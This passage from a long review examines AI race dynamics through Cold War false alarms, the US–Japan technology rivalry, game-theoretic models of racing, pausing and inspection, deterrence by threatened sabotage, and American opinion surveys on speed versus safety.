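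By September 1961 the United States had satellite photographs of the Soviet missile sites. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, recalled in his memoir that the intelligence agencies counted four Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. Belfield and Ruhl use his figures, but the declassified estimate gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Even 25 would have been a twentieth of the 500 once feared, and fewer than the Americans had.

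John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and he sped up missile production within months of taking office. The build-up continued after the figures were corrected, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary responsible for most of this build-up, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. Belfield and Ruhl see a further harm in the rush to build ICBMs. The missiles arrive so quickly that a president has only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning, and the rush brought that situation about sooner.

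The US Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap, but the government sidelined their views. They were right, though they also had an interest in the outcome, because they competed for money with the Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles. An outsider could not have settled the question by discounting interested opinions, because everyone offering an opinion had an interest. Satellite photographs settled it because people could count the launch pads in them without relying on a general's judgement.

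These episodes do not show that the United States caused the whole arms race. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who used detailed records in the 1970s to dispute that claim. He found that American forecasters overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s but usually underestimated them in the 1960s. War on the Rocks, a national security site, describes three Cold War studies by people who feared that American arms policy had relied too much on an "action-reaction" model, in which each side builds because the other has. If the critics are right, the Soviet Union would have built many of its missiles whatever the Americans did, and American restraint would have achieved less than McNamara's remark suggests.

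### What this implies for AI

Belfield and Ruhl still recommend that governments gather intelligence on their rivals energetically and judge it calmly. They want governments to avoid what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, in which a state builds forces poorly matched to the dangers it faces.

They think AI is especially prone to false alarms because software is harder to verify than ordinary weapons. They cite Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily. Other countries may then spend heavily to copy an ability that nobody has. Khrushchev's bluff about missile production had a similar effect, leaving the Soviet Union facing many more American missiles than before.

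In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl saw little basis for warnings of an "AI gap" in China's favour. The United States and its allies dominated the chip supply chain and influential research, and more than 85 percent of Chinese PhD students in the United States stayed after graduating. The American lead in chips is still large, but Chinese models were only about six months behind American ones in tests in 2026.

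Outsiders can test China's AI models more easily than they could test Soviet missiles in 1958, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and an American laboratory can download them. Computing capacity is harder to measure. An estimate of China's compute that may be wrong by a factor of ten could cause the same kind of alarm as the missile forecasts did, and a secret military project would not appear in public tests.

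### Japan and the lists of critical technologies

In the 1980s Americans worried about losing an economic race to Japan, an ally. Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in several advanced industries, and the Soviet threat was fading. The US government, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of technologies in which the country had to lead. Ding and Dafoe use this rivalry to test whether officials could tell which assets were strategic in their sense.

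Many of the lists lacked a clear standard. A review of six reports from 1987 to 1991 found that they defined technologies broadly and used different criteria and time horizons. In 1990 the federal government set up a National Critical Technologies Panel as its main way to decide which technologies were critical. The panel stated no criteria, so its choices depended on the opinions of 13 people from government and industry. Most lists ranked technologies by usefulness and took no account of whether companies would develop them anyway. Four influential reports listed biotechnology, for example, but none examined whether it already had enough federal money. A congressional research office thought biomedicine might have more than it needed and suggested moving some of the money to uses such as agriculture and waste management.

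Poor definitions also distorted the trade figures. In 1986 the Commerce Department reported that the United States had a $2.6 billion trade deficit in high-tech industries, which led to new councils and commissions. Statisticians had counted everything those industries sold, including scales and cash registers, which belonged to the same industry as computers, "Office and Computing Machines". When an analyst counted high-tech products instead of industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

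Labelling a whole industry strategic can lead to bad policy. In 1986 the US government did this with machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, and persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports for five years. Many machine tools were standard models that no single country controlled. New suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were starting to reduce America's dependence on Japan, and the limits held them back too. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on the few types where Japan dominated American imports, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

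Meanwhile the Pentagon missed a real dependency. In November 1988 Avtex, an American textile company, announced it would close because of foreign competition. It was the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. Other fibres could have replaced it, but approving them would have taken longer than the existing stock would last. The government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. A list of critical technologies could easily omit something as ordinary as rayon, just as Japan's AI policies omit Ajinomoto's insulating film.

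The Pentagon handled software badly for a different reason. Each service wanted to control its own projects, and none gained enough from a common standard to give up that control. The Pentagon knew that software was important, but its weapons used about 400 programming languages and variants. It created a standard language, Ada, but then gave the office in charge of introducing it at most $7 million. When officials called contractors together to agree on standards, the Air Force sent nobody. One Pentagon official admitted that adopting almost any existing language would have worked better.

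Some of Washington's decisions made sense, such as protecting supercomputers more actively than steel. Supercomputer makers learned from each generation how to build the next, while steelmaking methods had spread widely. By 1993 American companies had 85 percent of the European public-sector supercomputer market.

Ding and Dafoe believe that choosing the wrong assets hurt American competitiveness, but their evidence on the size of the harm is thin. They cite a study finding that the lists had little formal effect on federal policy, and lists that officials mostly ignored cannot have done much damage. They also acknowledge that Japan's economic troubles weakened its machine-tool industry, which removed the long-term danger whether or not American policy was sensible. The case suggests that officials under pressure from a rival struggle to identify what matters, but it is weaker evidence that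 their errors decided the outcome.

### Jeffrey Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, later argued more broadly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even one invented elsewhere, than by dominating a new, fast-growing industry. Many scholars think countries rise by dominating such an industry, which they call a leading sector. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the book and includes his reply.

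The technology takes decades to spread because companies must change how they work and find people who understand it. Ding therefore puts most weight on what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that make a new technology part of ordinary engineering. A country with a few brilliant inventors may fall behind one with many competent engineers. Skill infrastructure included evening lectures at mechanics' institutes in the first industrial revolution and computer science degrees when computers spread.

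He compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions:

- Britain led the first. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says that the famous growth of its cotton industry mattered less than the gradual spread of iron machinery through the economy.
- Germany led in chemicals during the second, but the United States gained the greater advantage by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries.
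- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the third. Computers spread faster and more widely in the United States, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

The British case does little to distinguish the theories, because Britain led in both cotton and machinery. Germany and Japan are better tests, since each led in a celebrated industry but failed to overtake the country that used new technology more widely. Ding supports these histories with a statistical comparison of computer use across more countries.

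David Kang, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation for why Japan never matched the American economy. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the American output per person. Ding replies that the share was about half, which would still have required twice the American output per person. He adds that Japan's challenge was real, because its output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent.

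Those two percentages are inconsistent. With half the people, each producing 85 percent as much, Japan would have had about 42 percent of American output. The higher figure probably uses market exchange rates from the mid-1990s, when the yen was unusually strong. Kang's point about size is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests. But total economic size does not explain why American productivity pulled ahead in the 1990s, which is the subject of Ding's theory.

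Daniel Drezner objects that historians can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, which makes the theory hard to use. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, for instance by counting how many fields have patents that mention a technology. Drezner also doubts that politicians will plan for benefits decades away. Ding responds that they can at least avoid self-defeating policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

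If Ding is right, the United States should worry less about Chinese companies copying its best models and more about whether American hospitals, factories and government agencies use AI well. He considered the United States better placed than China in 2024 because it had more software skills and its companies adopted new technology more readily. China's 2025 AI Plus policy is meant to address this weakness.

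### Could AI break the pattern?

An AI system that helps to build its successor might give its owner a kind of advantage that Britain and the United States never had, since a steam engine could not design a better steam engine. In their review, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask the related question of whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread.

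Whether the leader pulls away depends on how fast progress accelerates. If the best systems in two countries double in ability every year, a country that is six months behind stays six months behind, and its systems remain about 70 percent as capable as the leader's. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: a year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. After a year, the leader has twice its original ability and is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Ten and a half months later, it has 16 times its original ability and is almost five times as capable as the follower. In that case, a small lead can become decisive before the follower can copy anything, and adoption in hospitals and factories matters much less.

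Progress cannot keep accelerating like this for long if new chips, power stations or experiments take a fixed time. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns from the research itself. Even a country with a far better model would have to connect it to its factories and armies, and some of that work is physical or political. Germany failed to do this with its radar in 1939.

AI could also depart from Ding's pattern and help countries that are behind. Skilled engineers are the scarce resource in his theory. If AI systems could do most of their work, a country with few software engineers could adopt the technology almost as quickly as the United States, provided it could buy or rent access. The American advantage in skills would shrink even if American companies kept the best models.

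### How scholars chose these cases

Belfield and Ruhl wanted to warn about false alarms, so they chose two famous ones. Their cases show that intelligent, well-informed people can badly misjudge a rival, but not how often this happens. Even three cases chosen at random would be too few to tell. If half of all alarms were false, all three would be false one time in eight.

Ding and Dafoe chose the rivalry with Japan because officials had left many documents about it, because it resembles the present contest with China, and because enough time had passed to judge the results. They also considered using the American reaction to Sputnik. They say their case illustrates their theory but does not prove it. Ding's later book covers all three industrial revolutions, which reduces the temptation to pick convenient examples, but there have been only three, and the countries also differed in size, resources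 and luck.

Governments have also sometimes worried too little about a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Soviets had been far ahead in biological weapons for well over a decade, but they still lost the Cold War.

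## Mathematical models of racing and caution

There have been too few technology races to show how often rivalry makes states less careful. Researchers can use mathematical models to change one condition at a time, such as the size of a lead, and work out how rational competitors would respond. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, and many of the numbers in the AI models are guesses.

### A lead divided by enmity

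Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it), and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

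Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its options are then worth:

- overtaking: s − Δ
- letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)

The follower holds back if s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to this level without tempting the follower:

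leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

This matches the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as from letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). At an enmity of 1, the same lead gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead.

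The rule describes the safest stable outcome, but less safe ones can also exist. If the follower has already dropped all its precautions, a leader with a lead of 0.2 must cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, even at an enmity of 0.5. The follower gains nothing by restoring its precautions on its own, because it loses either way.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

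| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Such a team has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would make those wins more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. When both teams know both capabilities, a leader has to take risks only if its rival is close, which is why full information is safer than private information in the last row.

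Facts that correct an exaggeration can reduce risk, even if facts about a close race increase it. Better information would have calmed American fears of a missile gap, because forecasters in the 1950s overestimated the Soviet Union. The model does not cover this case, since its uninformed teams do not overestimate their rivals.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With µ and enmity both at 1 and full information, the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were presumably far from the frontier. Still, the model gives every team the same attitude to risk, so it leaves out the danger that the least careful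 team wins the race.

### Safety technology and decisive races

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states instead of research teams. Hatz reports that they combine the dilemma of a nuclear arms race, in which a state weighs gaining power against risking catastrophe, with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race. They also find that closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. More surprisingly, they find that investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems.

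A made-up example shows how a safety technique can increase the risk a state takes. A state can deploy a system today with a 30 percent chance of disaster or wait a year and face a 10 percent chance. Because it fears a rival, it will deploy today if the risk is below 25 percent. At 30 percent, it waits. Then a new safety technique cuts both risks by a third, to 20 percent and about 7 percent. The state therefore deploys today, and the risk it takes doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

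*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how states choose their level of safety when they are unsure of each other's capabilities, and how the decisiveness of the race affects the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is completely decisive, because even the smallest advantage in score wins everything. If a small advantage only slightly improved a state's odds, the state would be less tempted to neglect safety to gain it, and less alarmed to learn that a rival was close. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the proposal, from the early nuclear age, to put dangerous technology under international control.

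### When competitors can hold back together

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* each decide once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, and a disaster can happen only while the most capable system is ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases, with α larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

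The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves, staying level with safety research. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival does not slow down in return. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a rate of disaster, compares with these two numbers:

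- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth is worth the danger, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- Between the two numbers, racing and pacing are both stable. Each company will pace if it expects the other to do so, and race if it expects a race.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but permanent racing is not, because slowing down pays even against a rival that always races.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, which is in the middle range, and both companies would do better by pacing. But a company slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to make it race.

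Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. At a g of 0.8 they would be 0.2 and 0.4, so a danger of 0.3, previously too low to sustain pacing, would now be enough. Stafford and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, because in their model better safety makes a premature system more acceptable. Here it reduces the extra growth a company gains from running ahead. Either effect could dominate in practice.

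A greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where players race to AGI however large the catastrophe would be. The paper argues that actors rationally abandon precautions when the loss from coming second seems infinite, because no finite disaster can outweigh it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that falls behind loses only some of its profits. A government that believed Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world would be closer to the pessimistic case than one that only wanted its companies to sell more software.

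Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If a company can develop a model for six months before outsiders notice, and g is 0.5, it can secretly gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could shorten it by tracking models before their release. This is consistent with the earlier finding that information can be dangerous, because the teams in that model learned who was ahead before making a single choice, while these companies learn whether a rival is still holding back and can respond if it isn't. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, so a race could deprive companies of the information they need to end it.

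### Gan's split of the causes of speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure why competing laboratories hurry. In its model, three laboratories advance from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

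Gan asks how much safer one month of delay must make the world before a laboratory accepts it. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, the month must reduce the total danger, measured as a cumulative hazard, by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving profits later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.25 points. It counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, which raises the requirement by 0.5 points. Delay also reduces its chance of winning commercial leadership, which raises the requirement by another 7.5 points.

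Gan then removes these causes from the model. The table shows the results, with the 37 months calculated from his formula.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They race but count all the danger their own research adds | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

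The common rule lowers the risk by 69 points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or about 91 percent of the total. But if the laboratories already count all the danger they cause, removing the contest lowers it by only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent. The order matters because the causes multiply. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same prize.

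The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at that speed. The figures therefore do not prove that commercial competition causes most of the hurry. He shows only that impatience and ignored danger cannot explain such a fast race if the danger is that great. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

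One careful laboratory reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. Without a limit on speed, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the laboratories use the added safety to race harder. Under a common rule, the same increase in safety research leaves a risk of 4 percent.

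The risk also rises with the number of competitors. In Gan's model, which gives each additional laboratory its own computing power, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing laboratories and 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. These results favour merging projects, but the calculations leave out the harm of concentrating power in fewer hands.

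### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Some people who favour racing argue that a country far ahead has room to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. The rule of lead divided by enmity supports this argument, since a larger lead allows more safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about countries, adds that a leader may be able to pause for longer than its lead suggests.

A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops, then:

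catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If copying provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and the result is about 2. A leader six months ahead, roughly the measured American lead over China, could then stop for a year before the follower caught up. If the follower copied nothing, it would catch up in six months. Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and inferred the share of copying from it, rather than measuring how much China copies.

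He calculates that the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader spends its whole 12-month lead on a pause with safety research, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. A country that already had such a lead could therefore get most of the benefit of a joint one-year pause by pausing alone.

Racing to gain a lead differs from already having one. The table uses invented dates, counted from today, to compare a leader that keeps its normal pace with one that races and then waits for its rival.

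| | Leader reaches the dangerous stage | Rival reaches it | Possible pause | Total time for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps its normal pace | Month 48 | Month 54 | 6 months | 54 months |
| Leader races, rival does not respond | Month 36 | Month 54 | 18 months | 54 months |
| Leader races, rival speeds up | Month 36 | Month 45 | 9 months | 45 months |

When the rival does not respond, racing triples the possible pause but adds no time in total. It moves 12 months of safety research from before the dangerous stage to after it. That helps if researchers learn much more from advanced systems than from earlier ones, but it does harm if merely having such systems is dangerous. If the rival speeds up in response, the total time shrinks. Slowing the rival instead, as export controls aim to do, can add time without making the leader hurry.

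Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as researchers can handle systems at least as capable as the ones they have. When capability is about to overtake safety, developers must hold back. A race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, so developers reach each new level knowing less about safety. A pause at the end could make up for this, but only if it is long enough and the leader takes it.

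Fudenberg and Koh give reason to doubt that a leader would use its lead for caution. In their model, a leader waits for safety research if it is not too far behind, but races forever if the gap is large, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth. A leader far ahead of safety research therefore has the least reason to wait. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since work continued after the Alsos Mission found that Germany had no bomb.

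### An agreement with a clock

A pause longer than the leader's catch-up time needs the rival's cooperation. Gan's companion paper gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody stops it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances

Each country is tempted to cheat, since 3.2 is more than 2.5. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development, and the cheat gets only 1.0. With a probability *p* of being caught, cheating stops paying when:

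1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5, so p = 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32%

Inspectors can therefore discourage cheating without detecting every violation, but they need to detect it in time. This becomes harder as the pause continues because factories keep making chips, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power and catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. More frequent inspections can make up for the shorter warning time until they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating.

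In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 25.5 months if both countries also committed to the same safety research, or 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes an American–Chinese pause of five years, far longer than any of these periods. Also limiting the number of chips would slow the process that ends the agreement in Gan's model, but inspectors would have more to check.

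Even this result depends on what the follower gains by cheating. In the calculations, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the final stage first. Cheating is therefore a serious threat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country can use it to attack its rival.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

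In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage can restrain states even without an agreement. A country that rushes to dominate others through AI may lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or succeed, which endangers its rivals. Either way, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers because sabotage is relatively easy.

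Under Gan's payoffs, such a threat could lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If sabotage left a cheat with 0 instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race, the chance needed would fall from 32 to about 22 percent (0.7 ÷ 3.2). But this works only if the cheat believes that its rival would carry out the threat and that the attack would succeed.

According to Gan's summary, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that deterrence may be temporary because technology changes. After Iranian attacks, the Emirates considered dispersing and burying its data centres, and a government determined to build advanced AI could similarly make its computers harder to destroy.

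A state must also recognise a dangerous project in time to stop it. Estimates of China's computing power are so uncertain that a government could miss a real bid for dominance or attack an ordinary commercial data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, placing them far from cities and telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate. These measures would reduce the danger, but they require some of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage is meant to replace.

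It can be difficult to stop a rival from developing a strategic technology. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States might start a preventive war to stop a rival's AI development, or become the target of one, and that such a war with a near-equal rival would probably be extremely damaging for the country. It recommends American restraint to reduce that danger, arguing that this would benefit the United States rather than its adversaries.

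### Assumptions nobody has measured

Most of these models assume that safety slows development. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, careful developers pay an extra cost and advance more slowly than careless ones. Rendall and colleagues also say that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. Long tests before release plausibly do slow development, but some safety work also makes products better. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Nobody knows how much speed a laboratory would gain by dropping all its precautions, and if the gain were small, rivalry would give it little reason to drop them.

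The models also differ on who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster affects all teams equally. In *To regulate or not*, the careless developer bears the risk. A government deciding whether to race would need to know which kind of accident is more likely, since a danger that falls mainly on the careless gives them a stronger reason to be careful.

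Enmity also has no agreed measure, and the results depend heavily on it. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can take complete precautions if enmity is 0.2 or less, but has an 80 percent chance of disaster if enmity is 1. Gan likewise says there is no evidence to guide his choice of values for survival and strategic control, so his figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

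His estimates also depend on what happens after the first country reaches the most advanced stage. If its success ends the danger everywhere, perhaps because it can stop the other country's project, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. If the other country continues and faces its own risks, that pause leaves a 79 percent chance, about the same as when both race.

The chance of catastrophe may be the most important unknown. Gan's account of the three laboratories does not hold if that chance is below about 12 percent, because impatience and ignored danger alone would then make them race faster than he assumes. The surveys of AI researchers he cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the chance should be higher in his scenario, which assumes very rapid progress, but nobody has observed such a period to estimate it from.

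## Surveys, experiments and war games

Mathematical models rely on assumptions about how people respond to a rival. Surveys and experiments can test whether talk of a race changes what people want, and war games, in which people play opposing sides, can show what they choose when they face a rival. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and few of the participants make decisions about AI for a government.

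### Messages about an arms race

In a framing experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the messages. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a 2018 American survey that used this method. The polling company YouGov supplied a sample of 2,000 adults, matched and weighted to resemble the American population, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.

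Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups, of about 500 people, read one further message:

- The nationalism message argued for investing more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks message warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control. It quoted Elon Musk on AI competition as the likeliest cause of a third world war.
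- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be a disaster or could benefit the whole world.

Respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The table uses figures from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* and leaves out people who were neutral or unsure.

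| | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The messages made little difference. The nationalism message did not increase support for military investment. Only the war-risks message had a statistically significant effect, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes as a 27 percent decrease in agreement with military investment. That figure is the fall in the average score on a scale from −2 to 2, from about 0.614 to 0.446, not the share of people who changed their minds. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six.

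Even this effect may be partly luck. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents and had no such effect. Musk's talk of a world war may have frightened people more than Hawking's more hopeful words, but with three messages and two statements there were six chances to find an effect. If the comparisons were independent and none of the messages worked, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶).

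The experiment also cannot show whether race talk makes people more willing to race, because the control group had read about an arms race too. A Brookings Institution survey from August 2018 comes closer to testing this. It found that 30 percent of American internet users wanted their country to develop AI for warfare, rising to 45 percent if adversaries were already doing so. A rival's actions may therefore matter more to people than an official's warning about them, although respondents could easily guess the purpose of the second question.

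Many of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. On average, respondents saw a 48 percent chance that the two countries could cooperate to make AI safe and aligned with human values. Such expectations matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a competitor may hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same.

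No later study appears to have repeated this experiment with a control group that reads nothing about a race. Researchers have instead tested the design of regulation, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does in seven countries. No one appears to have tested the comparison with oil or gold either, so the claim that the oil comparison makes people more competitive is a guess. A researcher could test it by telling one group that AI is the new oil and another that it is the new electricity, then asking both about export controls and safety rules.

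Public opinion is also a poor substitute for leaders' views. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of an AI race could push China into racing, but testing this would require evidence about Chinese decision-makers, and no American survey reaches them.

### Do people think their country is behind?

Fear of losing the AI race depends partly on who people think is ahead. In the 2018 survey, half the respondents rated American AI research, and 46 percent of them called it above average or the best in the world. The other half rated China's, and 53 percent of them said the same. Belief in China's strength seemed much greater by June 2026. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced as to say the United States was, though many were unsure.

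The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not measure a trend exactly. But the 2026 answers clearly conflict with the evidence on chips and models, which puts the United States ahead. This mismatch could matter because politicians can win votes by promising to close a gap that does not exist, as the false missile gap shows. Zhang and Dafoe's survey did not test whether accurate information about each country's abilities would change people's opinions, and the Center for the Governance of AI recommended studying this.

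### Speed or safety rules

Polls that make people choose between speed and safety have found large majorities for safety. Gallup asked Americans about this between 25 April and 5 May 2025, together with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report the results from a nationally representative sample:

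- 80 percent wanted the government to keep its rules on data security and AI safety, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly".
- 9 percent wanted it to put the speed of development first, "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security".
- 11 percent were unsure.

Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents. Yet 79 percent of all respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59 percent must have held both views (80 + 79 − 100).

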